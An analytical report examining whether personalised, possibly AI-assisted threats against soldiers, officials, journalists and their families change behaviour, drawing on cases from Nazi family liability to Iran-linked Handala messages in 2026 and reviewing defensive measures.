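The Nazi regime targeted relatives mainly as a deterrent. After officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, the Gestapo imprisoned the wife of Claus von Stauffenberg, who had planted it, and sent his children to a home under a false surname. Vercruysse, in *Desertion Leads to Resettlement*, quotes Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, saying that month: "The clan is liable for each and every one of its own." The regime called this Sippenhaft, or family liability, and also threatened deserters' families.

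Loeffel (2007), in *Sippenhaft, Terror and Fear in Nazi Germany*, argues that the authorities applied family punishment patchily, but that the fear it caused largely made up for this. A later book, *Family Punishment in Nazi Germany*, describes it as a vague threat that never became law. On Kalyvas's account, vagueness should weaken a threat because people need to know what will keep them safe. But soldiers did know that staying at their posts would give the authorities no reason to arrest their wives. They didn't know whether leaving would really lead to punishment, and few could rule it out when the police had their family's address.

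Most German soldiers kept fighting, but the threat to their families can't fully explain why. The army also executed roughly 15,000 of its soldiers for desertion, and many men believed in the war or would not leave their comrades. Vercruysse and Janz note that historians have given family liability little attention.

Luxembourg offers a harder test, because few of its soldiers wanted to fight for Germany. Germany annexed the country in practice and began conscripting its young men in 1942. If a man deserted or went into hiding, the authorities could seize his family's property and resettle his parents and siblings deep inside the Reich, as they did to many families. The threat was selective and the regime could carry it out, yet about 3,500 of a little over 10,000 conscripts evaded service or deserted. Some may have thought that their relatives would survive resettlement, and by 1944 they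 could expect the Allies to arrive soon. More men would presumably have evaded service or deserted without the threat, but nobody knows how many.

Exiles have the opposite problem, since they are safe while their relatives are not. Dana Moss, Marcus Michaelsen and Gillian Kennedy have studied how Middle Eastern governments interrogate, detain or fire the relatives of exiled critics. Some exiles stop speaking out, some cut off contact with their families to protect them, and others carry on regardless.

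Moss's earlier work on Libyans and Syrians in the United States and Britain shows how much the effect of threats depends on whether the regime can still harm people's relatives. Before 2011, fear for relatives at home kept most of them away from public protest. During that year's uprisings, many spoke out. Some did so because their relatives had fled or the regime had already harmed them, so silence no longer protected anyone. Others thought the regime could no longer carry out its threats. Libyans came out faster than Syrians, whose government still seemed able to punish families. Accounts given after the event may make people's choices look more calculated than they were, but the timing is hard to explain if the threats had not been holding people back.

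China has gone further and used relatives to make people act. Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group, reported in 2022 that Chinese police claimed to have "persuaded" 230,000 citizens to return from abroad between April 2021 and July 2022, mostly suspects in telephone and internet fraud. Local notices warned that suspects' children could lose their places at school. The police had a strong incentive to inflate the total, and some people would have returned anyway because a country expelled them or their money ran out. Even a small fraction of 230,000 would be thousands of people who travelled home to face arrest.

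The police could reach these people's families, say exactly what they wanted and stop the pressure when the suspect arrived, so they could offer the assurance that coercion needs. But being able to reach relatives isn't always enough. In 2018 two men left a note at the New Jersey home of a former official from Wuhan, promising that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. Chinese agents had already brought his elderly father over to plead with him. He stayed. His wife and children were in the United States, where the police were on his side, and obeying meant a decade in prison. In 2023 an American jury convicted three men over the campaign.

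### Officials and journalists in peacetime

People who threaten officials and journalists in peaceful countries usually hold nobody hostage, and their targets can rarely tell who they are. Their threats still deter people. Julie Posetti and colleagues surveyed 901 journalists in 125 countries for UNESCO in late 2020 and published the results as *The Chilling*. Nearly three-quarters of the women had experienced online violence, which covers abuse as well as threats. In response, 30 per cent said they had censored themselves on social media and 20 per cent had withdrawn from all interaction online. Only 4 per cent had quit their jobs and 2 per cent had left journalism.

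The gap between falling silent and quitting is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, so journalists who had suffered abuse may have been keener to answer, while those who had left the profession would rarely have seen the questionnaire. Self-censorship is also hard to report accurately, because people have to estimate what they would have written otherwise. Some will blame threats for a choice they made for other reasons, and others won't admit they were frightened.

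Some of this fear is well founded. In UN Women's *Tipping Point* survey, published in December 2025, 42 per cent of the women journalists linked an attack or harassment in person to abuse they had received online, compared with 20 per cent in 2020. The two samples weren't drawn in the same way, so the true rise may be smaller, but a journalist can't assume that someone who threatens her online won't also attack or harass her in person.

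Staff turnover records from American election offices avoid the problems of self-reporting. Researchers for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found that the share of local election offices that changed their chief official within four years rose from 28 per cent in 2004 to 39 per cent in 2022. Threats against election workers surged after the 2020 presidential election, but much of the rise in turnover came before that, as older officials retired and the work got harder. The records don't show why people left, and surveys about their reasons miss many of those who did.

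Evidence that a threat changed an official decision is rarer and mostly second-hand. Senator Mitt Romney told his biographer that a Republican congressman had wanted to vote for Donald Trump's second impeachment in 2021, but voted against it out of fear for his family. The congressman never said so publicly. Doing so would have revealed to his voters that he had voted out of fear, and shown the people threatening him that threats worked.

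A more visible test came in December 2025, when Indiana's state senate voted on a new congressional map that Trump had demanded. Around a dozen legislators had received threats or been targeted by false emergency calls meant to send armed police to their homes. Governor Mike Braun, who supported the map, also reported threats, so the threats didn't all push in one direction. The senate rejected the map by 31 votes to 19, with 21 of the 40 Republicans voting against it. One of them, Greg Walker, had been the target of a false call and said he refused to be intimidated.

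The senators had political reasons for their votes too, and nobody knows how many would have voted differently without the threats. But a recorded vote is public, and a politician who seems to have yielded to a threat may lose more than one who defies it. A reporter who drops a story or a senator who decides not to make a speech avoids that risk, because they can give any reason or none. The person who sent the threat may never find out that it worked.

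## What has happened when soldiers and their families were threatened directly

Armies have even more reason than politicians or journalists to keep quiet about a threat that worked, because admitting it would invite more threats. The public record of threats to soldiers therefore consists mostly of messages that recipients or senders have shown to reporters, with little about what the recipients did next. The table lists the main cases since 2014.

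| Recipients | Personal element | Known role of AI | What the sender asked for | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian soldiers, from 2014 | Own phone | None | Retreat | None |
| Five American military wives, 2015 | Name and family | None | Nothing | None |
| US paratroopers in Kuwait and their families, 2020 | Contact details | None | Leave the region | None |
| Soldiers on an exercise, published 2019 | Details of their lives | None | Various, by deception | Some left their posts, no rate published |
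| Families of Russian dead, 2022 | The dead man's identity | Recognising faces | Nothing | None |
| Iranian commanders, 2025 | Name, rank and family | None | Flee and renounce the government | None |
| US personnel in Bahrain, 2026 | Phone number | None | Nothing | None |
| US military families, 2026 | Addresses and schools | None | Unknown | None, though some troops changed hotels |

"None" in the AI column means only that nobody has reported AI use. A sender could have used a chatbot to translate or draft a threat, and the recipient would have no way to tell.

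### Texts from unknown senders

Starting in 2014, Ukrainian soldiers fighting Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine received texts from strangers. The Associated Press collected some of them in 2017. In one, the sender told soldiers that their bodies would be found when the snow melted. In another, the sender called them meat to their commanders. The AP's reporters concluded that the senders were probably using equipment that imitates a phone mast and reaches every phone nearby. The texts seemed personal because they arrived on a soldier's own phone, but everyone in the trench could get the same message.

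Colonel Liam Collins, who then ran the Modern War Institute at West Point, described a crueller variant in *ARMY* magazine in 2018. Soldiers got texts saying their side had abandoned them, and minutes later their families got texts saying their sons were dead. When the relatives rang the soldiers, Russian artillery fired on the place where so many phones had become active. Collins gave no figures for how often this happened. If he is right, the Russians were using the families' fear to locate the soldiers, not to change their minds.

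The front line barely moved between early 2015 and February 2022, so the texts didn't cause a collapse. They could still have frightened some soldiers into leaving the army when their contracts ended, which the position of the front line would not reveal.

Some threats came under a false name. In February 2015 five American military wives received death threats from a group called the CyberCaliphate, which claimed to belong to Islamic State. "We know everything about you, your husband and your children," it wrote to one of them. Three years later the Associated Press reported that the group was probably Russian, and that the women's email accounts had also been targeted by Fancy Bear, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. This was an early case of personal targeting, since the senders had picked the women individually. But they made no demands, and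 a wife who tried to appease Islamic State would probably not have been appeasing the people who threatened her.

Two years later, American soldiers at a garrison in Bavaria, Germany, received a series of similar threatening messages, including some that reached a soldier through a private Facebook page (Van Schaik, 2017, *Soldiers, families prone to social media threats*). Army intelligence officials there suspected foreign adversaries.

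The messages of January 2020 are better documented. After the 82nd Airborne Division sent roughly a brigade of paratroopers to Kuwait as tension with Iran rose, their families began to report menacing messages from strangers. Navy Times' *Family members of deployed paratroopers receiving menacing messages* (2020) reproduces one from an Instagram account with General Soleimani's portrait. The sender told the reader to leave the Middle East at once if they wanted to see their family again. Other senders made up kidnappings to scare relatives. The journalists found no indication that a state had sent the Instagram message, and one official thought some of the others looked more like phishing.

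That sender did make a demand, but no paratrooper could meet it. Anyone who left would have been a deserter in a foreign country, and only the US government could bring the brigade home. The clearest effect was the army's own response. Two American sources told the reporters that commanders had cut off the paratroopers' wifi, fearing that hackers had taken contact details from phones using it. If that is correct, a few crude messages and a suspected leak made it harder for a whole brigade to talk to their families, and that could have hurt morale more than the threats did.

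### People who knew whom they were dealing with

The one test in which soldiers are known to have disobeyed orders involved no threats. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, ran it during a military exercise in an allied country, with the organisers' permission, and published an account in 2019. Its researchers posed online as people and groups connected with the exercise to see how much the soldiers would give away. They identified about 150 soldiers, worked out where several battalions were, and got some soldiers to leave their positions against orders. Janis Sarts, the centre's director, told *Wired* that everyone has a button, which might be money, a date or a family matter, depending on the person.

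This exercise is the best evidence that personal information can change what soldiers do on duty, but it is weak evidence. The centre gave no success rate, so "some soldiers" could mean two or twenty. Leaving a post during an exercise risks a reprimand, whereas in a war it may get friends killed. Most importantly, the soldiers did not know they were obeying an adversary, so the exercise, like the phishing trial, tested deception rather than threats.

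After the invasion of February 2022, Ukraine contacted Russian families on a much larger scale, this time with the help of AI. *The Washington Post* reported that April that Ukrainian officials had run more than 8,600 facial-recognition searches using software from the American company Clearview AI, comparing the faces of dead and captured Russians with online photographs. The IT Army, a group of volunteer hackers that supports the government, said it had used these matches to inform the families of 582 dead soldiers. Some families received photographs of the body. One recipient refused to believe the news until the sender sent a picture of the man's papers, and then asked, "Do you want me to die?"

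Ukrainian officials presented the messages as a courtesy to families whose government was hiding its losses, though they also wanted Russians to know about those losses. The recipients were not being coerced, because the person they would have wanted to protect was already dead. Parents whose sons were still alive might have taken the messages as a warning, but only if they heard about them. Nobody surveyed either group, and 582 families are too few to affect a national poll in a country of more than 140 million.

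Israel's calls to Iranian commanders come closest to coercion as the theorists define it. On 13 June 2025, hours after Israeli strikes had killed several of Iran's most senior officers, Persian-speaking Israeli operatives began telephoning other commanders. *The Washington Post* obtained a recording in which the caller tells a general that he has 12 hours to escape with his wife and child, or he is on Israel's list. The caller also wanted a video of the general renouncing the government, and the general asked how to send it. According to the *Post*'s sources, the Israelis made such threats to more than 20 people, some by letters under the door or through their wives.

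The threat was unusually believable. Israel had just killed men of the same rank, and within days it also struck Ali Shadmani, the general who had replaced one of them. The caller named an act, a deadline and a way out. Even so, there is no sign that the general who received the call ever made the video, and people who knew of the operation believed he was alive and still in Iran. No senior commander is known to have defected publicly because of the calls.

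If the general had renounced the government on video, he would have risked execution for treason, and any relatives who stayed behind would have been at the mercy of the security services. Israel could promise to stop hunting him, but it could not protect him from his own government. The calls may have worked in ways that nobody outside Iran could see, for instance if an officer turned down a promotion or spent the week moving between safe houses. Israel also wanted to make it harder for Iran to fill the dead men's posts. Iran did fill them, although nobody has said how many candidates refused.

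### Handala's messages to Americans in Bahrain

The fullest recent case began during the war between the United States and Iran. American strikes started on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases around the Persian Gulf. One was the naval base in Bahrain, home of the US Fifth Fleet. The Navy flew hundreds of sailors from there back to the United States, according to NPR's *Evacuation of U.S. troops from Mideast base sends community groups scrambling* (2026). By late April a shaky ceasefire was in force.

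The Navy expected something like this. On 17 April it sent all its personnel a notice, *Threat Awareness and Cyber Hygiene Recommendations During Operation Epic Fury* (U.S. Navy, 2026), whose title refers to the American operation against Iran. The notice reported a campaign by "adversary cyber actors" to influence sailors and their families psychologically and trick them into opening harmful links.

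On Monday 27 April, people at the base began receiving WhatsApp messages on their personal phones, signed "Handala". HSToday's *U.S. Troops in Bahrain Targeted by Iran-Linked Hacker Group* has the longest published version. The senders claimed that Iran's missile units knew the recipients' identities and were watching their every move. They threatened to attack with drones and two types of missile, accused the recipients of killing schoolchildren in the Iranian town of Minab, and suggested that they "call your families now and say your final goodbyes". The messages came from a Bahraini business's phone number, which the senders had probably faked or hijacked, and linked to Handala's website. People in Israel received similar messages the same day.

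Handala appeared in December 2023 as a group of pro-Palestinian hackers, named after a cartoon of a refugee boy. The US Justice Department treats it as a front for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, and in March 2026 it seized four websites that the ministry had used for hacking and intimidation, two of them with Handala in their names. DomainTools' *MOIS Linked MOIST GRASSHOPPER / Homeland Justice / KarmaBelow80 / Handala Hackers* (2026), an analysis by an internet-security company, reached the same view with high confidence, finding that Handala shared websites and methods with two other supposed hacker groups that had attacked Albania and Israel. However, Rempfer's *Iran-linked hackers sent menacing texts to US service members* (2026) notes that Tehran might not direct everything the group does.

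The day after the messages, Handala said it had published the details of 2,379 US Marines in the Gulf. The group has carried out real break-ins, but it also has a record of exaggerating. It got into the personal email of Kash Patel, the FBI director, and badly disrupted Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. The table compares its claims about soldiers with what others have established.

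| What Handala claimed | What others have established |
|---|---|
| It had published the details of 2,379 Marines | At least some of the data looked authentic to the Pentagon, but some phone numbers were incomplete or out of date |
| It knew the home addresses, families, commutes and shopping habits of tens of thousands of US personnel | Nobody has confirmed this |
| Missile units were watching the recipients and would soon strike | Naval investigators called the threats unsubstantiated |
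| It had taken pictures through the phone cameras of 700 Israeli security personnel (September 2026) | Only the group's own statement, which Iranian state media repeated |

The Pentagon's early view comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Raw Story's *Thousands of US service members targeted in suspected Iranian cyberattack*. The information about faults in the phone numbers comes from Rempfer. The September claim appeared in Press TV's *Handala hacker group publishes selfie images of 700 Israeli ‘security’ personnel* (2026). *Iran-linked Handala hackers leak US Marines data, send chilling WhatsApp threats* (Cluley, 2026) reports Handala's boast about addresses and habits. Cluley, a security writer, thinks the group may have collected old leaks and information that data brokers sell, as state hackers often do. He adds that where the data came from hardly matters to a Marine who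 gets a message that names them and threatens their family.

The messages arrived on people's own phones, but the ones reporters published mention no name, unit, address or relative. The quotations in different reports match almost word for word, so the senders seem to have sent a single text to everybody on a list, which software has been able to do for decades. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that AI wrote or tailored the messages.

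The senders may not have known where all their recipients were. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service, which opened an inquiry with the FBI, described the recipients as people with "prior or current service" in the Gulf region. A sailor who had already gone home would have learned from the message that Handala was not watching every move. The agency refused to say how many recipients there were, so the public does not know whether there were dozens or thousands.

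Missiles and drones had already hit the base, so the recipients had good reason to fear another attack. But a missile aimed at a base endangers everyone there, whether or not Iran has their phone number. Handala had sent an indiscriminate threat to people individually. It also demanded nothing, so recipients could not make themselves safer by obeying. In Pape's equation, the messages therefore do not change a soldier's choice, because they make the danger of staying no easier to avoid.

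One objection is that data about individuals can help to aim weapons. Army Times' *Scary and silencing troops families receive threats from foreign bad actors* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told a senator in April that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. The answer covered the whole theatre of war and did not mention Handala. A recipient who had read it would have had a better reason to take the claim of surveillance seriously.

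*Iran-Linked Hackers Send Threats to US Marines*, a Caspian Post article citing a CNN report, describes the only response on record. The hackers posted a screenshot in which one recipient had answered "Good luck", with sunglasses and American flags. The article also reports that civilian staff and families got messages, and that naval investigators regarded the campaign as digital harassment meant to create fear. One cheerful reply doesn't show how the other recipients felt, and people who were frightened had no reason to write back.

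### Threats that named schools

Other Americans had been receiving worse threats. Sarah Streyder, whose husband serves overseas in the US Space Force, runs the Secure Families Initiative, which organises military families politically. She told Army Times that she had heard from families in the Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy. The threats had begun a few weeks after the first strikes on Iran, before Handala's messages, and seemed to come from people connected with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which are separate from the intelligence ministry.

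These senders used email, social media and texts, and their messages included the names, home addresses and schools of service members, spouses and children. Some threats seemed to go to anyone who had served in the region. Others struck Streyder as "hyper personal", because the sender apparently suspected a particular person of taking part in a particular operation. These threats are the closest publicly known example of the method that Michelson predicted. No one has said whether AI helped compile the details or write the messages.

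Streyder also said that members of the Guards had come to hotels in a Gulf country and asked about Americans staying there, so the service members had to keep moving from one hotel to another. Moving took time and probably sleep from people at war, but they moved because of the visits, not the messages.

Her account of the families is vaguer. She called the threats "scary" and "silencing", and said fear had greatly affected how openly families felt they could talk about their lives. Journalists attacked online reported the same kind of silence. Her evidence is second-hand, and her organisation exists to draw attention to what military families go through. The families would not speak to the newspaper because they feared for their safety and worried about retaliation. Their refusal supports what she says about silence, but it means nobody could check the details.

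Handala has since tried to look more capable of violence. On 26 April, the day before the Bahrain messages, a group calling itself the Handala Popular Resistance Front claimed to have burned the car of an Israeli security officer and released a video of the fire. Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, judges in *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026) that the intelligence ministry is probably behind this group too, though it did not confirm whose car it was. It describes a network of online accounts that offer people in Israel and elsewhere money to spy and carry out attacks, and thinks the shared name is meant to make each part seem more frightening.

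Its report also describes an account, promoted by one of Handala's sister groups, that in 2024 promised $70,000 to anyone who injured a leader of an Iranian opposition movement in Albania. That is fourteen times the $5,000 assumed earlier for acting against one person. At that price, carrying out threats would be an even larger part of a campaign's cost. Attacking an ordinary soldier would presumably cost less than attacking an opposition leader, and burning a car less than injuring someone. Nobody knows whether the account paid out.

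The Navy took the danger seriously enough to change its habits. The U.S. Navy's *Epic Vigilance* (2026), a notice of 19 August, listed threats to personnel and their families on social media, often with their private information published, along with drones over bases and attempts to get through the gates. The Navy told everyone to make their accounts private and remove anything that linked them to the service. A few weeks earlier it had ordered most commands, except those under a full admiral, to take their leaders' portraits and biographies off the internet, according to KSL's *Why is the Navy directing sailors, Marines — and their families* (2026). The campaign has imposed these burdens, although a sensible navy might have taken the same precautions without any threats.

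Handala's most recent claimed targets were prisons across the United States rather than soldiers. CNA's *Iran-linked hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats to jails* (2026) reports that in November the group claimed to have sent the prisons bomb threats.

### AI-made videos and fake appeals

During the war, AI-generated videos reached American military families through their social media feeds. Task & Purpose's *Military families face waves of AI videos meant to sow discord*, written about two weeks into the fighting, describes invented soldiers weeping beside rubble or coffins, one of them holding a small photograph of a dead friend. Real footage, official posts and older kinds of falsehood circulated alongside these videos. An Iranian official claimed that Iran had captured American troops, and other posts showed a fighter jet supposedly shot down over Basra. Corrections followed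 hours or days later.

Some of this was fraud. Ellen Gustafson, who founded a project that tracks foreign manipulation and scams aimed at military families, had seen fake fundraising pages and people reusing pictures of real soldiers who had died. The people running those pages wanted money and would not have cared whether anyone left the army. Other posts were propaganda, probably meant to turn families against the war, such as one contrasting the Israeli prime minister's son in the sunshine with "your son" in a coffin. Gustafson also came across AI-generated pictures of statues of dead Americans in Tehran, and could not say whose purpose they served.

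None of this was coercion, because nobody threatened the viewers or offered to stop if they complied. It also wasn't personalised, since "your son" meant any viewer's son. An operator could combine coercion and personalisation by sending a mother a fake video of her own captured child, but there is no public report of that happening in this war.

The effect on morale is uncertain. Shannon Razsadin, who runs the Military Family Advisory Network, reported a lot of anxiety, and Gustafson thought such emotional material was "incredibly damaging" to troops' morale. But these families had relatives under missile attack and little idea of how long the war would last, so they would have been anxious even without fake videos. No survey separated the two causes. Corie Weathers, an army wife, said families really wanted to know whether their service member was safe, and fake videos make that harder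 to find out.

That confusion could affect how families react to threats, though it is hard to say how. People who have seen several false reports of disaster may be quicker to dismiss a threatening message, but they may also stop trusting genuine warnings. In March, troops in the Middle East shared what looked like official US Cyber Command guidance that several popular apps were no longer secure. The command had not sent it, and its origin was still unclear a month later (Nieberg, 2026, *Navy tells sailors to 'beware' of dating apps, button-up social media*).

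### What nobody has counted

Hostile senders can reach soldiers and their relatives on private phones, and in at least some cases they know where the children go to school. There is little sign that AI has tailored any of these threats. No government or researcher has published a count of the resignations, refused orders, failed re-enlistments or lost working days that followed from threats to named people, though these outcomes matter most to Michelson's forecast. The closest measure is still the drop in victories among German pilots.

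Counting resignations would not be enough to tell whether the threats worked, because the threats arrived during a war. If fewer sailors who were based in Bahrain re-enlist, the missile strikes on their base, the evacuation and the long separation from their families could each explain the drop.

The Marine Corps may be able to get better evidence from Handala's own list. The Corps knows which Marines re-enlist, ask for a transfer or report sick, and it could find out which of the 2,379 people listed actually received a message. Some of the phone numbers were out of date, so some people probably heard nothing. Changing phone numbers has little to do with a Marine's commitment, so comparing those who received a message with those who didn't would be close to a natural experiment. If a quarter of those listed came up for re-enlistment within a year and half of these had received a message,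 each group would have about 300 people. Their re-enlistment rates would have to differ by about eight percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The comparison would be flawed because Marines whose numbers were out of date may have served longer, and they would have read about the list in the news. It would also miss an effect of two or three points, which seems to be the most a single uniform message was likely to have. If the Marine Corps has tried anything similar, it has not published the result, and it would have good reason not to if the result were bad.

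## Which findings carry over to AI-run threats

Until the Marine Corps or someone else publishes such a comparison, any estimate of what AI-run threats can do has to rely on evidence from older kinds of pressure. Bombing and sanctions have the longest records. Both make people miserable, but their government seldom gives in because of it.

The table lists six ways threats to named people differ from bombs and trade bans. In the last column, "stronger" means the difference is a further reason to expect the threats to fail, and "weaker" means the older record may understate how well they work.

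| | Bombing | Sanctions | AI-run personal threats | Case for expecting failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Death, injury, lost homes | Lost income, some deaths over years | Mostly fear, sometimes lost money or reputation | Stronger |
| Shared or private | A whole town suffers | A whole country, unless the sanctions name people | One household, often in secret | Weaker for individuals, stronger for governments |
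| Sender | Known | Known | Often unknown or disguised | Stronger |
| Does obeying bring safety? | Only if the government obeys | Only if the government obeys, and unclear for named people | Possibly, if the recipient can do what the sender wants | Weaker in theory |
| Can the sender carry it out? | Already doing so | Already doing so | Often online, seldom in person | Stronger |
| What the target can do | Shelter or move away | Smuggle or find other trade | Report it, ignore it, get help, or give in | Stronger if the armed forces help |

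### Six differences

The bombing record is a good guide to how a government would react to AI-run threats, but a poor guide to how the recipients would. The severity of the harm matters most to governments. Germany's government fought on while Allied bombs killed hundreds of thousands of its people. A campaign of messages would kill few people or none, so a cabinet weighing the suffering of a whole population would hardly notice it. But a family judges the danger to itself, so a message that is trivial to the state can overwhelm the person who opens it.

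People in bombed towns suffered together, and the authorities could see who needed soap and food. Threatened families have tended to keep quiet, as some American ones did this year, and a frightened person who tells nobody gets no help. The finding that Germans despaired but carried on may therefore not apply to them. Personal loss, the closest the older evidence comes to a private injury, also lowered German morale more reliably than the tonnage of bombs dropped on a town. However, Douhet's theory depended on people demanding peace together, which they can't do about threats that each of them is hiding.

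People in Hamburg knew who was bombing them, whereas recipients of AI-run threats may not know who is sending them. They may rally less against an unknown sender, because they don't know whom to be angry with. But such a sender, like the false "CyberCaliphate", can't assure them that the threats will stop if they comply. For a coercer this loss is bigger than the gain, though it matters little to someone who only wants to distress the recipients.

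Personal threats might do better than bombing on the fourth point. A Hamburg housewife couldn't stop the raids by behaving differently, and an Iraqi couldn't lift the sanctions. If a soldier can leave the army, a threat tied to that choice would be selective, and the evidence from bombed Vietnamese hamlets would not apply. However, most personal threats on record asked for nothing, or for something the recipient couldn't do, so the older findings fit them well.

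Unlike bombs and embargoes, a threatening message also needs something else to make it credible, usually a war that is already going on. In Bahrain, missiles had hit the base before Handala wrote to anyone. Away from a war zone, most senders can carry out only the digital harms that Michelson describes, and a bank or a commander can undo many of those.

Finally, a threatened soldier belongs to an organisation with its own police, lawyers and housing, and can ask it to find out whether the threat is real. Germans under bombing had shelters and trains to the countryside, and Rhodesians under sanctions had smugglers, but neither had anyone who could check a threat for them. The organisation can help only if the soldier reports the threat and the organisation acts on it.

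### Conceding, fighting worse and leaving

Forcing a government to concede is the least likely of these results. Private threats cause too little harm to influence a cabinet directly, and the public can't turn against a war because of suffering it never hears about. If the threats become public, they may well rally people behind the government. An adversary could threaten the ministers themselves, but ministers have bodyguards, and politicians who are seen to yield suffer politically. Sanctions on rich Russians failed for a related reason, since the people they hurt did not make the decisions.

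Lowering a unit's performance is much more plausible, because it doesn't require anyone to obey. A pilot who can't concentrate flies worse even if he doesn't know who sent the message, what would satisfy them, or whether complying would end the threats, all of which he would need to know for coercion to work. This is a form of denial. The U.S. Navy seems to read some of the harassment this way. Its August notice describes coordinated campaigns meant to test security responses and "personnel endurance" at widely scattered places.

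Older military research also supports the idea that pressure can work on soldiers when it fails on civilians. Adena and colleagues cite Stephen Hosmer's 1996 RAND review of American air operations in four wars. Hosmer thought demoralising enemy troops could be an important result of bombing. In his view, bombing did this mainly by showing them that defeat was inevitable and by loosening discipline in their units. He treated Germany as an exception because its soldiers were indoctrinated and loyal to their immediate comrades. But the soldiers in that review were being bombed, and a text message doesn't reproduce that experience.

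Driving people out of the service falls between the other two. The recipient has to act, so the threat must seem real and leaving must seem safer than staying. Conscripts can't just resign, and volunteers usually have to wait for their contracts to end, so losses would build up slowly. The evidence from journalists suggests that far more people go quiet than leave their jobs. The people most likely to leave would be those already thinking about it, perhaps because a husband or wife wanted them home, and it would be hard to tell how much the threat contributed to their decision.

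An enemy who wants soldiers to leave may do better by offering them safety than by threatening their families. Ukraine's military intelligence service runs a project through which Russian soldiers can arrange their own surrender. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *I Want to Live* treats it as the latest step in a progression from the leaflets of the 1991 Gulf War towards reaching enemy soldiers directly. Unlike the Handala messages, the project gives soldiers a specific thing to do and a believable promise about what will happen if they do it. It needs no threat of its own because the soldiers are already in danger at the front.

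### An illustration with assumed numbers

The damage depends heavily on whom a campaign reaches. If threats reach 20,000 people in a force of 100,000, and 5 per cent of them resign, go sick or can't do their jobs as a result, the force loses 1,000 people, or 1 per cent of its strength. Most armies have a larger share of their people off sick or on courses.

Now suppose threats reach 60 per cent of a group of 500 specialists whom the force can't quickly replace. Those 300 people perform 20 per cent worse, the middle of the 10 to 30 per cent range for German pilots after raids on their home towns. The group loses the equivalent of 60 people's work, or 12 per cent. The other figures are assumptions, and the later rows of the table show what happens when threats have less effect than the raids did.

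| Group | Reached | Effect on each person reached | Loss to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force of 100,000 | 20% | 5% chance of being disabled | 1% |
| 500 specialists, threats as strong as raids | 60% | 20% worse performance | 12% |
| 500 specialists, threats half as strong | 60% | 10% worse performance | 6% |
| 500 specialists, threats a quarter as strong | 60% | 5% worse performance | 3% |
| The same, with half as many reached | 30% | 5% worse performance | 1.5% |

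The 12 per cent depends on the assumed reach and effect, not on the size of the group. Threats that reached 60 per cent of the whole force and cut those people's performance by a fifth would also reduce the force's overall performance by 12 per cent. But an attacker can find out more about each of 500 people than about each of 100,000, so assuming a higher reach for the smaller group is reasonable. The 5 per cent for the large force is a guess too, though it is close to the 4 per cent of women journalists who told the UNESCO survey that they had quit their jobs over online violence.

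A campaign against the 300 specialists hardly needs AI. A researcher in the phishing trial took seven minutes per message, and at that rate one person could write to all 300 in 35 hours. Writing to 20,000 soldiers would take more than a year of full-time work. AI therefore makes the most difference to the campaign against soldiers, which does the least damage.

There are good reasons to put threats without bombs in the lower rows. The pilots' home towns were actually burning, and letters and visits home confirmed it. The effect also grew as raids accumulated, and a message is much weaker than even one raid. Germans could see from the raids that their government's boasts were false, but a threat that nobody carries out is no evidence of who is winning.

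A threat could still do more than this suggests if it reaches the right household, because some of the pilots' families had probably moved away from the bombed towns, which would have weakened the measured effect of the bombing. A threat may also add to the fear that real strikes are already causing, much as the BBC's broadcasts seem to have had more effect where bombs were falling. The half-strength row, a loss of 6 per cent, might then be closer to the truth, but there is no published figure for threatened soldiers with which to choose between the rows.

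### What defenders can change

Defenders can try to reduce either the share of people a campaign reaches or its effect on each of them. Most official effort since 2025 has gone into reducing the share reached.

The U.S. Navy's notice of 17 April 2026 asked sailors to have their personal details removed from search results, set their accounts to the strictest privacy settings and stop posting if they could. It also asked them to have friends and relatives check before posting pictures of them. These steps can protect ships as well as families. Nieberg reports that a French sailor had given away an aircraft carrier's position by logging a run in a fitness app. In a later order, the Navy argued that official biographies helped adversaries "track, profile, and target our personnel", according to Navy Times' *Navy instructs commands to remove portraits, biographies from websites*.

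The Navy has published no evidence that any of this reduces threats or their effect. In the phishing trial, tailored emails fooled people with a lot of public information about them online no more often than people with a little, so trimming an online profile may not make a message less convincing. But removing an address or the name of a school does make it harder for someone to turn up there. Out-of-date phone numbers probably protected some of the Marines on Handala's list in a similar way.

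The United States has also tried to stop its adversaries from buying the data. Under a presidential order, the Justice Department wrote a rule to keep Americans' sensitive data from "countries of concern", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, according to *DOJ’s New Frontier* (2025) by the law firm Gibson Dunn, and was fully in force by that November. According to *DOJ Data Security Program compliance* (2025) by the law firm DLA Piper, it bans selling the covered datasets to those countries or to people tied to them. It also restricts what American organisations can pass to employees, suppliers and investors there.

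The rule addresses a real weakness, since researchers had bought records on service members cheaply and legally. But it doesn't cover most sales within the United States, so a buyer who hides behind an American company could still get the data, though both the buyer and the company would be breaking the law. It also does nothing about data that brokers have already sold or hackers have already stolen. Handala published its list of Marines a year after the rule took effect. The group may have used old leaks, so this doesn't show that the rule failed, but nobody has published evidence that the rule has made personal data harder for Iran to get.

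Warning people in advance is cheaper. In November 2025 the US Army's intelligence chief, Lieutenant General Anthony Hale, emailed more than 1.1 million soldiers and civilians about foreign agents approaching them online. The message, reproduced in Lowe (2025), *Army’s Top Spy Warns of Growing Threat*, told people to report any approach within 24 hours. It dealt mostly with fake job offers, and learning to distrust flattery may not prepare a soldier any better for a threat. Two months earlier a charity for military families had released a video of entirely computer-generated service members to show how convincing AI fraud had become. The charity was responding to impostor fraud, which drew nearly 43,000 complaints from the military community in 2024 and took an estimated $178 million, according to Military Times. Neither the Army nor the charity seems to have checked whether its warning changed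 anyone's behaviour.

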